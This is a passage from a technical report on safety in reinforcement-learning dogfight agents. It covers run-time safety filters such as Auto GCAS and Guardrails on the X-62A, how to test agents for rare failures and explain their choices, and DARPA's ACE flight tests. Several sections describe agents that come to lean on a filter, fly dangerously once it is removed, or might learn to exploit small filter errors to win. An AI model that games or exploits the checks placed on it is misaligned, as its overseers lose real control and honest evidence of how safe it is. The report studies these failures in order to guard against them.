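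Even an adjustable agent may not offer every useful trade-off. Most of these methods maximise a weighted sum of rewards, and Källström and Heintz point out that this can miss some policies whatever the weights. Suppose a third policy in the dogfight example wins 53% of fights and loses 15%. It scores higher than patient manoeuvring only if the penalty for a loss is less than 0.3 times the reward for a win, and higher than the head-on attack only if the penalty is more than about 0.47 times that reward. No penalty satisfies both conditions, so an agent that maximises a weighted sum never chooses this policy.

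A commander who would accept losing up to 15% of fights might well prefer it to patient manoeuvring. The multiplier method would probably miss it too, because that method also maximises a weighted sum at any moment. To find it, a developer would need to combine the rewards using something other than a simple sum, or test many trained policies and compare their wins and losses directly.

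## Safety filters that override the agent in flight

A safety filter checks each of the agent's commands before it reaches the aircraft and alters or replaces any that would risk breaching a safety limit. Unlike penalties, limits on losses and risk measures, which change what the agent learns, it leaves the policy as it is. Engineers also call this approach run-time assurance, and F-16 pilots have flown with one such system for more than a decade.

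### Automatic ground collision avoidance

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning his F-16 at nearly 9 G. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*). The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 ft above the ground.

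Auto GCAS continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the recovery starts as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The autopilot abruptly rolls the aircraft upright, pulls about 5 G until it is clear of the ground, and then hands control back.

In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro ranks the design's priorities: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because a system that kept taking over during low-level attacks would be little use to a fighter pilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that test pilots diving at the ground didn't want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The designers therefore made the system wait until 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain, when a computer can still react in time but a pilot can't.

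The automatic ground collision avoidance system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure, according to Shapiro. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014.

The same arrangement suits a learned agent, because the filter's guarantee doesn't depend on what produces the commands. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can verify a fairly simple filter instead of a complex controller, and needn't repeat the work each time the controller changes. That advantage shrinks if the filter is a neural network. In *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning*, Sevgili, Cilan and colleagues (2026) trained such a network for a jet training aircraft. The penalty for hitting the ground was as large as the greatest reward for perfect flying.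 They tested the system only in simulation and give no success rates.

### States from which the backup always works

A filter that waited until the aircraft reached its minimum altitude would act too late. Hobbs and colleagues therefore define the safe set as only those states from which the aircraft can stay within the limit, which excludes some states that haven't broken it yet. For example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph is outside the safe set because it can't stop in time, even though it hasn't hit the wall.

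For an aircraft in a dive, the boundary of the safe set depends on how much height the recovery uses up. If the aircraft keeps a constant speed $V$ and pulls $n$ G from a dive angle $\theta$ with its wings level, it loses

$$\Delta H = \frac{V^2}{g}\,\ln\frac{n-\cos\theta}{n-1}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 460 mph with a 5 G pull, and with the AlphaDogfight hard deck of 1,000 ft as the limit, this gives:

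| Dive angle | Height lost in the recovery | Lowest safe altitude |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 470 ft | 1,470 ft |
| 60° | 1,670 ft | 2,670 ft |
| 90° | 3,160 ft | 4,160 ft |

An aircraft at 2,000 ft in a 60-degree dive is still well above the hard deck, but a 5 G pull can't keep it there. A 9 G pull would lose only about 860 ft, so the same aircraft would be inside a safe set built on the harder recovery. A gentle backup manoeuvre therefore makes a filter step in earlier and leaves the agent less room to fight. (The real margins are larger, since rolling upright and building up the G both take time.)

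### Guardrails on the X-62A

Auto GCAS switches abruptly from the pilot to the autopilot. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter called Guardrails that makes the change gradually. Many times a second, it simulates what would happen if the aircraft began its backup manoeuvre now. In the flight tests, the backup was a level 180-degree turn, which leads away from a boundary.

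Guardrails then finds the point on the simulated path that comes closest to a limit and takes the distance there as its safety margin $m$. It also checks that the path ends in a state from which the aircraft can stay safe, here a completed turn. The margin sets a blending factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,m)}, \qquad u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}$$

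$u$ is the command that reaches the aircraft, and $\beta$ sets how close to a limit the aircraft must be before the filter has much effect. If the designers choose $\beta$ so that $\lambda$ is 0.5 at a margin of 500 ft, then $\lambda$ is 0.25 at 1,000 ft and 1 at zero margin. If the pilot commands 0.4 G at the 500 ft margin and the backup commands 1.4 G, the aircraft receives a command of 0.9 G.

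Singletary and colleagues prove that the aircraft can't leave the safe set, whatever the pilot does, because the backup has full control by the time the margin reaches zero. Their proof uses a mathematical model that treats the jet as a point, ignores wind and assumes that the nose points exactly along the flight path, so it applies to a real aircraft only as far as those simplifications hold.

They tested Guardrails with the US Air Force Test Pilot School on the X-62A, an F-16 modified for trying out flight-control software. Over five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024, it completed all 14 test points, although the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits:

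- **Load.** The pilot pulled hard on the stick with the limits set at 0.2 and 4 G. Guardrails never commanded more than 4 G, but the measured load overshot by fractions of a G because the controls didn't respond exactly as the model predicted.
- **Altitude.** The pilot pushed against a ceiling of 22,700 ft and a floor of 18,700 ft. The aircraft stayed between them, and $\lambda$ never quite reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control.
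- **Boundaries.** The pilot flew straight at an invisible wall in the airspace. Guardrails turned the aircraft to fly alongside it, then cancelled about 25 seconds of attempts to roll towards it.

In the hardest tests, all three kinds of limit applied together. One of these lasted ten minutes, with repeated attempts to break through.

The aircraft bobbed near the altitude limits as control shifted quickly between the pilot and the backup. Guardrails also began to act well before the aircraft reached the floor. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by giving the backup more control, but they chose to leave the pilot more authority. An agent in a low-altitude fight would face the same trade-off, since its opponent may still be able to use the space that the filter takes away.

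A human flew the aircraft throughout the September 2024 flights, although learned agents have fought live dogfights in the same aircraft. A pilot trying to break the limits is a severe test, and the proof doesn't depend on who gives the commands. But an agent trained with the filter for millions of simulated fights might learn to exploit small errors that a pilot would miss, such as the brief overshoots in load, whenever they helped it win. The flights can't rule that out.

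### Keeping clear of another aircraft

None of the 14 test points involved a second aircraft, and Singletary and colleagues leave collision avoidance in the air to future work. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, studied it in simulation. A control barrier function, the idea on which Guardrails is also based, is a number $h$ that is positive while the aircraft is safe and negative once it has broken the limit. The filter chooses the command closest to the one the agent wanted that also satisfies

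$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha(h)$ shrinks to zero as $h$ does. The aircraft may approach the limit quickly from far away but only slowly when it is near.

Suppose $h$ is the distance to the opponent minus 500 ft, the minimum separation in the training rules, and $\alpha(h)$ is half of $h$ per second. The filter then limits the closing speed to 1,250 ft/s at 3,000 ft, the maximum range of the contest's gun. Two aircraft flying nose to nose at 600 mph each close at 1,760 ft/s, so the filter would have to intervene by about 4,000 ft, before either could score a hit.

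A more permissive rule would let a head-on pass begin, but it might then require a manoeuvre the aircraft can't perform. If $\alpha(h)$ were twice $h$ per second, the filter wouldn't intervene until the aircraft were 1,380 ft apart, too late for even a 9 G turn to preserve 500 ft of separation. Molnar and colleagues leave limits on the aircraft's controls out of their formal guarantee, although those limits determine whether escape is possible in a head-on pass. They instead tune the filter so that its commands stay reasonable in their simulations.

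The opponent also makes the filter's job harder because it can turn towards the agent. Auto ICAS, the Air Force's combined system for avoiding ground and air collisions, relies on a data link through which aircraft share their position and speed. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* reports that the system did well in flight tests in 2017, but the service lacked a suitable data link for everyday use. Aircraft in a practice fight could share this data, but an enemy wouldn't. Without it, a filter has to estimate the opponent's motion and allow for its worst possible turn, so it must act even earlier.

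### Risks that a filter can't weigh

A filter can enforce any limit that its designers can state and the aircraft can stay within, such as an altitude, a load or a minimum separation. These limits don't measure whether an attack is worth its risk. In the running example, the head-on attack loses far more fights than patient manoeuvring, but the filter changes neither if both stay above the hard deck and outside the 500 ft bubble.

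A safety filter can protect the agent from hitting the ground more easily than from being shot down, because the ground doesn't manoeuvre. If designers required the agent to stay out of the opponent's weapon engagement zone, for example, the safe set would contain only states from which the agent could escape every possible attack. Against an equally capable opponent, there may be few or no such states within gun range, so the filter would have to keep the agent out of the fight.

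A filter can also create a tactical weakness. If it responds to the hard deck with the same wings-level pull every time, an opponent could drive the agent down to that altitude and wait for an easy shot. Banger's attempt to lure Falco below the hard deck failed, but the same tactic might work against a filtered agent even if the agent didn't crash.

Hobbs and colleagues say that a filter should add to confidence in the main controller and not replace it. A combat agent's reward and training opponents still determine which permitted attacks it chooses.

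### Do agents come to depend on the filter?

Developers can add a filter to a finished agent or keep it on during training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) treats the filter as part of the system on which the agent will later be judged, so it favours training with the filter on. The agent can then learn to account for the filter.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training with a safety filter on need not reduce final performance. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe command and leaves safe ones alone. Any safe policy passes through this filter unchanged, so the best safe policy is still available to the agent. The agent cannot do better than that policy through the filter, because all its filtered behaviour is also safe. An agent that learns the best policy with the filter on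 therefore performs as well as the best safe policy, provided the same filter stays on after training.

The reward still determines which manoeuvre counts as best, so even a perfect filter doesn't make up for a reward that fails to penalise losing the aircraft.

The proviso matters because an agent may learn to rely on the filter. If a filter always pulls the aircraft out of a dive in time, the agent loses no reward for commanding a reckless dive. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran the main study of this, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents, with ten random starts in each of 88 set-ups, to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft without breaking speed limits. In some set-ups, they also penalised the agent during training each time the filter stepped in. They then tested every agent 100 times with the filter and 100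 times without it.

The table gives docking results for one of the two learning algorithms. The first filter simulates a backup manoeuvre, as Guardrails does, but switches to it completely. The second uses a safe set computed in advance.

| Task and filter | Penalty for interventions | Docked with filter on | Docked with filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions, simulated backup | No | 92% | 34% |
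| Two dimensions, simulated backup | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions, simulated backup | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions, simulated backup | Yes | 89% | 92% |
| Two dimensions, safe set worked out in advance | No | 85% | 83% |
| Two dimensions, safe set worked out in advance | Yes | 88% | 89% |

Agents sometimes became dependent on the filter. In the first row of the table, they failed most of the time once it was removed. The penalty reduced this dependence but also made the agents less successful with the filter on. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty did well with or without the filter. Results also varied between random starts of the same set-up, so a developer can't assume that a second training run will turn out like the first.

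The agents in the fifth row also depended on the filter, although they still docked without it. The filter stepped in on about 242 of the 349 steps in an average flight. With it off, the agents broke a speed limit on about 155 of 230 steps. Agents that were trained with the penalty triggered the filter only about once per flight, and broke a limit about once per flight when it was off. A combat agent could likewise keep its win rate without the filter while flying far more dangerously, so developers should count interventions and violations as well as wins.

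Hamilton and colleagues found dependence less often with their other algorithm, which, like Pope and colleagues' method, rewards varied actions. But with the filter in the last two rows, agents trained with this algorithm docked in fewer than 6% of flights in every set-up. They had hardly learned the task, so their results are weak evidence about dependence in a capable agent.

None of these tasks has an opponent. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, come closer to a dogfight with a game for two four-legged robots on a field about 5 metres long. Each tries to reach the other's end first, and a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In a second version, one robot attacks and the other defends. Wu and colleagues trained agents with a filter that had itself learned against a worst-case opponent. They also trained agents by four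 other methods, and tested these both without the filter and with it added afterwards:

| Training method | Wins in the race: without filter / filter added | Wins in attack and defence: without filter / filter added |
|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 56% / 51% | 68% / 46% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 53% / 54% | 51% / 42% |
| Cost limit at each policy update | 38% / 41% | 22% / 31% |
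| Cost limit with an adjustable multiplier | 37% / 45% | 63% / 50% |
| Trained with the filter | – / 77% | – / 78% |

In the race, adding the filter after training made every agent safer, by as much as 22 percentage points, but changed win rates little. In the attack-and-defence game, where the robots come into close contact more often, it lowered three of the four win rates, one of them by 22 points. Wu and colleagues explain that agents trained without the filter keep proposing unsafe moves, so the filter keeps interrupting them. Agents trained with the filter won most often in both games.

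Even agents trained with the filter broke a safety rule in about 10% of races, because a learned filter isn't perfect. In ten real attacks against a human opponent, the robot trained with the filter scored seven times and broke a rule twice.

Wu and colleagues also prove that, with perfect filters on both sides, agents can reach strategies that no other safe strategy can exploit. The proof doesn't cover opponents willing to break the rules, but the tests included them. The strongest beat the filtered agent by a net 11% of games, and beat agents trained by other methods by 54% to 75%. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for a dogfight, where an enemy has no reason to stay outside a 500 ft bubble and could fly straight at the agent so that the filter turns the agent away.

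## Measuring aggression in simulation and explaining it

A developer can fly an agent through thousands of simulated fights before it controls a real aircraft. Those fights show how aggressive the agent is only if the developer records more than who won. Suppose two agents each fight the same opponent 300 times, with these invented results:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the opponent destroyed | 180 | 180 |
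| Only the agent destroyed | 6 | 75 |
| Both destroyed | 0 | 30 |
| Neither destroyed | 114 | 15 |
| Fights with a pass closer than 500 ft | 12 | 210 |
| Median closest pass | 900 ft | 180 ft |
| Median time to first shot | 48 s | 7 s |

Agents A and B both win 60% of their fights, so they rank equal on win rate. But B loses its aircraft in 35% of fights, compared with 2% for A, and comes within 500 ft of its opponent in 70% of fights, compared with 4% for A.

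Published evaluations can fail to separate deaths from timeouts. *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* evaluates agents by success rate, time to eliminate an opponent, and missiles used per elimination, none of which makes this distinction.

### Measures for each kind of aggression

The basic measure of whether an agent accepts more danger than it needs to is how often it loses its own aircraft, including fights in which both aircraft are lost. Drone researchers already record such outcomes separately. Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026), in *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, trained one drone to catch another in a net, and measured crashes as well as catches. They gave neither drone a reward when the other crashed, so that neither would learn to win by forcing a crash. *Intercepting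 an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports separate crash rates for the pursuers alone, the evader alone and both at once, and counts a catch only if the pursuers don't crash.

A high loss rate may only mean that the opponent is good. To show that the risk was needless, the tester has to compare the agent with another policy. Agent A wins as often as B against the same opponent, so B's extra losses, 33 in every 100 fights, bring it no extra wins. If every policy that loses less also wins less, whether the risk was needless depends on how many wins an aircraft is worth. The tester should also record the agent's remaining health after each win, since a win with 2% health left was almost a double kill.

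Testers can measure how often agents break safety rules by counting every fight with at least one breach, regardless of who won. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025) applies this approach to air traffic. Its loss-of-separation rate includes flights that came within 10 km of another aircraft but still reached their goal, and a second rate covers near-collisions within 0.2 km.

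The threshold should match the rule in question. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft passing within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. Two fighters, one 300 ft directly above the other, would not meet that definition but would break the 500 ft rule for practice fights.

Fast passes are also easy to miss. At a closing speed of 1,760 ft/s, an opponent crosses the whole 500 ft bubble in under 0.6 seconds, so a log with one entry per second may not contain the breach. With 50 entries per second, the closest recorded distance is within about 18 ft of the true distance.

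A simple count of violations gives a brief overshoot of 0.1 G the same weight as five seconds at 3 G over the limit, so the tester should also record the size and duration of each altitude or load violation. Separation breaches may also be caused by the opponent. To reduce this problem, the tester can repeat the tests against an opponent that always tries to keep 500 ft away, since the agent will then have caused most of the remaining breaches.

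Measuring early shooting requires the aspect angle, distance and time of every shot. The share of shots from above 135 degrees shows how often the agent attacks from the sector that the training rules prohibit. Time to first shot is harder to summarise because some fights end before the agent fires. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar bias in the time to catch a target. Averaging only the successes makes a weak pursuer that catches only easy targets look fast, so the paper counts every failure as the full 10 seconds.

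Recording the time to first shot as the full 300 seconds whenever an agent never fires would be misleading here, because an agent shot down after 5 seconds without firing would look patient. It is safer to report the share of fights in which the agent fired within 5, 10 and 20 seconds, and separately how often it was destroyed before firing.

### How many fights are enough

An agent that starts behind its opponent has less reason to gamble than one that starts in front. Testers should therefore fly every agent from the same list of starting positions, against the same opponents, and compare the agents start by start. DeMay and colleagues describe the AlphaDogfight contest's fight viewer, which showed a test-case number with each fight, so the contest had the means to do this. The list should include the mirror image of each start, because a network can learn to fight differently on its left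 and its right.

Suppose an agent completes 300 fights without a single violation. If its true chance of a violation is $p$ per fight, it gets through $n$ independent fights without one with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, an agent that commits no violations in 300 practice fights could still have a true violation rate of about 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 fights without a violation.

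The rule assumes that each fight gives new information, and repeated runs from the same start may not. If the simulator and both policies contain no randomness, ten runs from each of 30 starts are really 30 fights, and the limit is about 10%. In less extreme cases, testers can estimate the equivalent number of independent fights as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per start and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs from the same start. With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.3$, 300 fights are worth about 81, and the limit is 3.7%. Even that applies only to starts and opponents like those in the test.

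### Searching for rare failures

Random testing becomes very slow when failures are rare. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied an agent trained for 300,000 episodes to keep a simulated humanoid robot standing. The robot fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the rule of three, a tester would need to run about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than it took to train the agent.

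Uesato and colleagues found falls much faster by using data from the agent's earlier versions, which fell more often. They trained a second network on this data to predict the chance of a fall from a given starting pose. They then drew many random poses, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell. For the median agent, this took 33 episodes instead of about 110,000. For a driving agent, finding a failure took 5 episodes instead of about 1,000.

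The method works only if the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-ran 4,547 parking tasks from an agent's training log with the final agent and found that the log was out of date. The final agent succeeded in 71 tasks logged as failures, more than half of all the logged failures, and failed 20 logged as successes. A combat agent might similarly stop hitting the ground during training and start losing head-on passes instead.

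Xu and colleagues trained a model on the log to predict how a whole episode would unfold, and ran only the cases that looked riskiest in the simulator. With the same number of simulator runs, their method found 29% more new failures than the best existing method in parking, 22% more for a humanoid robot and 79% more for a self-driving car.

The choice of what guides the search matters a lot. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared several methods on agents that failed in fewer than 1% of random tests. Their own method starts with the tasks that people would expect to be hardest and spreads the tests widely. Another, MDPFuzz, relies mainly on low reward as a sign that failure is near. The table gives the average number of tests before the first failure:

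| Task | Random | Hardest first, spread out | Guided mainly by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 492 | 63 | 2,341 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 533 | 70 | 616 |
| Driving a car up a hill | 2,177 | 444 | 96 |
| Walking humanoid robot | 1,261 | 525 | 1,268 |

In the pole task, the reward-guided search did far worse than random testing because every successful run earned exactly the same reward, so the reward didn't distinguish near-failures from other successes. A success-rate objective has the same defect, since a win after a 50 ft near-miss scores 1, like any other win. A search for dangerous flying should therefore use the distance at the closest pass or the agent's remaining health, which change gradually as a fight becomes more dangerous.

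A search like this finds failures but doesn't measure how common they are. Importance sampling can recover the rate by giving less weight to failures from starting positions that the tester deliberately made more common. Suppose dangerous starts make up 1% of ordinary fights but 500 of a tester's 1,000 fights, and 40 of those 500 end in a violation. The violation rate from dangerous starts is 8%, so violations from these starts would occur in 8% of 1%, or 0.08%, of ordinary fights. The tester would have expected less than one such violation in 1,000 ordinary fights.

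Aviation engineers also use reinforcement learning to search for failures. In adaptive stress testing, a second agent learns to steer a simulation towards the most likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes using this method to look for near-collisions in prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The system's designers received the results during development. Looking for likely failures would suit a dogfight, because an opponent lucky enough to guess right every time could shoot down any agent.

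But combat testers have no agreed way to estimate how likely an enemy's manoeuvre is, and an enemy may choose an unlikely one on purpose. Stress tests and estimates of failure rates also don't cover every scenario, so neither guarantees how a system will perform, as the review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) points out.

### Explaining why an agent takes a risk

Once a tester has found a dangerous manoeuvre, the next step is to find out why the agent chose it. *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics* (Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues, 2025) adapts various explanation methods to simulated air combat to connect agents' tactics with reasoning that people can follow.

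One method splits the agent's expected reward into its terms. Many agents estimate $Q(s,a)$, the discounted reward they can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. If the reward is a sum of terms, so is the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i Q_i(s,a)$$

Here are invented estimates for an agent approaching its opponent nose to nose:

| Reward term | Continue head-on | Turn away |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying the opponent | +0.30 | +0.28 |
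| Losing its own aircraft | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| Closing in | +0.18 | +0.02 |
| Total | 0.28 | 0.22 |

The agent continues head-on because of the bonus for closing in. Without that bonus, turning away would be better, by 0.20 to 0.10. Turning away would also be better if the penalty for losing the aircraft were more than 1.5 times as large. These are only estimates of what a retrained agent would do, because each number is calculated as if the agent kept its present policy afterwards.

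Sun and Tan's simulator breaks down only the rewards each term has already given, so developers who want the agent's predictions of future reward have to train a separate estimate for each term. Researchers working with a two-dimensional dogfight simulator did this for three terms, which rewarded the agent for pointing at the target, being behind it and being at a suitable distance. Their agent turned and closed in on a target flying straight when it started from one position, but turned without closing in when it started from the mirror image of that position.

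Splitting the estimates by reward term helped to locate the fault. In the second fight, the distance term favoured speeding up, but the term for being behind the target favoured slowing down and outweighed it. However, the reward had no term for losing the aircraft, so the split could not show how much the agent valued survival.

Testers can also look at how the agent responds to its inputs. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained an agent to steer an aircraft around a no-fly zone. They calculated how much its highest reward estimate would shift if each input changed very slightly. In their sample flight, the zone's coordinates had the most influence while the aircraft was passing the zone, and the target had the most later. They interpret this as a shift from safety to reaching the goal.

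That reading is doubtful because the zone was in the same place in every flight. The network could not learn how to respond to a different position, so its sensitivity to the coordinates doesn't show that it would avoid a zone somewhere else.

A larger change to one input makes a better test. In a head-on approach, the tester could alter the agent's input so that the opponent's nose appears to point 20 degrees further away from the agent than it does. If the agent flies exactly as before, the opponent's aim probably has little influence on how it flies the approach. The altered inputs must still describe a possible fight, or the agent's response means very little.

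The third method compares the chosen action with alternatives. *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (2024) describes the counterfactual return, the reward that would have followed if the agent had acted differently at one moment. A tester can easily measure this in a simulator by saving the fight just before a head-on shot, then replaying it a few hundred times with the shot and a few hundred times with a turn away. If turning away wins as often and loses less often, the agent fired too early.

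The alternative has to last long enough to change the aircraft's path noticeably. At 50 decisions a second, one step of a 9 G turn leaves the aircraft only about 12 ft off its original path two seconds later, and the agent may steer straight back. Holding the turn for one second moves it about 430 ft.

A 2025 study of a simulated fighter jet compared the average reward for the agent's actions with the average reward for actions it did not take, over 1,000 episodes. Such a comparison can show that the chosen actions earned more on average in that simulator, which would mean the agent's behaviour fits its reward. Averaging over 1,000 episodes makes any difference less likely to be due to chance.

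The comparison can't show why the agent learned to prefer those actions. A large closing bonus, a short horizon and weak training opponents could all produce the same preference. Testing whether one reward term caused the behaviour requires retraining the agent with only that term changed. An average can also hide rare but serious mistakes. If firing head-on earns 0.1 more than turning away in 95% of situations and 1.5 less in the other 5%, it still earns 0.02 more on average.

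### What pilots can and can't judge

Pilots can notice problems that nobody thought to measure, such as an agent flying through the wreckage of its target. DeMay and colleagues designed the contest's fight viewer to resemble the tools that instructors at two US air bases use to debrief pilots after training missions. The viewer shows each aircraft's path, gun zone, health and control inputs, so an expert can see what the agent did and what it was responding to.

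Experts find it harder to judge whether an unfamiliar tactic is skilled or reckless. Aviation Week quotes the contest's two commentators, one of them DeMay, as calling Falco hyperaggressive and crediting it with "superhuman aiming ability". Both descriptions could be right. The training rules prohibit the head-on shot, so pilots reviewing it have seldom seen anyone do it well.

Learned agents' behaviour is harder to assess. Gorton and colleagues explain that developers traditionally build simulated opponents from experts' knowledge, so an expert can check whether the program does what it should. A learned agent explores new strategies with few restrictions, and its manoeuvres may not match anything an expert has described. Reviewers who know that the agent lost may also call a manoeuvre reckless when they would have called it bold if the agent had won.

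Testers could fix some of this by having several pilots watch recordings that stop just before the critical pass. Without knowing whether a person or a program is flying, the pilots would estimate the chance that the aircraft will be lost. The tester would then replay the fight from that moment several hundred times. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) provides a precedent for more formal review by putting agents through a regulated assessment framework with people involved in the tests.

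If the pilots expect a 40% chance of loss but the loss rate in the replays is 5%, either the pilots underestimated the agent's skill or the simulator leaves out a danger they know about. Adding realistic errors to the agent's information about its opponent, and counting collisions as losses, would help distinguish these explanations. The tactic is probably sound if the loss rate stays near 5%, but if it rises to 40%, the pilots were right about the real aircraft and the agent was skilled only in the simulator.

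## Flight tests and the rules for deployment

After the AlphaDogfight contest, DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) moved learned agents from simulation into the X-62A, the modified F-16 that later tested Guardrails. With people on board and a second crewed aircraft nearby, the agents had to stay within limits that the contest had not imposed.

### From simulator to live dogfight

In December 2022, four developers flew their own agents in the X-62A, using simulated weapons against simulated opponents, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). One of the four was Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems in 2021. Lieutenant Colonel Hefron reported no major problems, though the agents flew somewhat differently than they had in simulation.

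Before the live flights, developers added the structural limits missing from the early simulations. The test pilot Gregory Search (2025) describes in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* how the new agents also had to pass software simulations and then simulations that included hardware.

Live fights against a crewed F-16 began in September 2023, according to The Debrief's *DARPA's Groundbreaking "ACE" Program and X-62A Becomes First AI-Controlled Jet to Dogfight*. The X-62A first defended, then attacked, and finally flew nose to nose with its opponent. Kohler (2024) reports in the Air Force's account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, that the two aircraft came as close as 2,000 ft at 1,200 mph. That is probably a closing speed, with each aircraft flying at about 600 mph. Air & Space Forces Magazine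 gives the speed as Mach 2, which would be more than 1,300 mph.

Two aircraft 2,000 ft apart and closing at 1,200 mph would meet in 1.1 seconds if neither turned. That distance is still four times the minimum in the training rules, and Falco sometimes came within 100 ft. Under the contest's damage formula, an attacker that never gets closer than 2,000 ft can do at most 16% of the damage available in a full head-on pass. The tactic Falco used most would have done little damage at that range, although the live flights may have used a different weapon model.

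The published accounts don't explain why the aircraft stayed 2,000 ft apart. The test team may have set that distance as a limit, the human pilot may have turned away, or the agent may have learned to keep clear. Only the last would show that training had made the agent more cautious.

Kohler counts 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 21 flights before the dogfights started. Because the software kept changing between flights, a safe flight with one version is only limited evidence that the next is safe.

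Safety pilots on board could disengage the agent at any time, and Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. This is good evidence that the agents kept out of immediate physical danger, but weaker evidence about tactical risk, because the weapons were simulated and a safety pilot had no reason to intervene when the agent flew into the opponent's line of fire. The number of simulated hits the agent took would measure how much of that danger it accepted, but Hefron declined to give the results of the fights, citing classification.

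The agents also kept one of Falco's main advantages. Search explains that the agent in the X-62A received its opponent's data directly instead of having to work it out from sensors. The live dogfights therefore couldn't show whether an agent still seeks head-on attacks when it is less sure of its opponent's position.

### Checking the agents against the training rules

The Debrief reports that Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, said there were "no violations of the training rules" in the campaign, which implies that someone checked for them.

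ACE hasn't published the number of fights, which makes the result hard to interpret. Even if all 21 flights had been independent tests of one unchanging agent, seeing no violations would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. Each flight probably included several fights, which would lower that limit somewhat.

Some of the safety came from checks outside the agents. Johns Hopkins wrote the software through which every agent had to fly the X-62A. The university's Applied Physics Laboratory reports that its team built training rules and safety protocols into this work and monitored them in software before Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the aircraft in May 2024. Valpiani said that live fights began only after simulations showed that the agents were routinely safe.

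Rewards probably contributed too. Hefron said that the agents learned from billions of simulations under various rules of engagement, with rewards for doing the right thing and corrections for doing the wrong thing. But the published accounts don't give the reward terms, so nobody outside the programme can compare the penalty for breaking the separation rule with the reward for a kill.

The difference between rewards and checks matters because agents can come to depend on a safety filter. If the X-62A's software blocked forbidden manoeuvres, an agent could have attempted one in every fight and still have a clean record. The record is better evidence of safe flying if the software only raised a warning, but Johns Hopkins doesn't specify whether the software blocked or warned. Data on how often the software intervened, and how close the agents came to each limit, would show whether the agents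 stayed within the limits on their own.

### Measuring pilots' trust

ACE's designers wanted pilots to leave the close fighting to an agent and concentrate on the wider battle. A pilot who doesn't trust the agent will keep watching it and have less attention for the wider battle.

Test pilots flew in two-seat L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa while cockpit sensors recorded their physiological responses, which DARPA describes as clues to whether a pilot trusts the agent. They are only clues because a hard turn strains the body whether or not the pilot is worried. In January 2023, the Test Pilot School ran a simulator event to see how well pilots and agents were aligned, and it planned further flights to measure trust in the X-62A later that year. ACE does not appear to have published results from any of this work.

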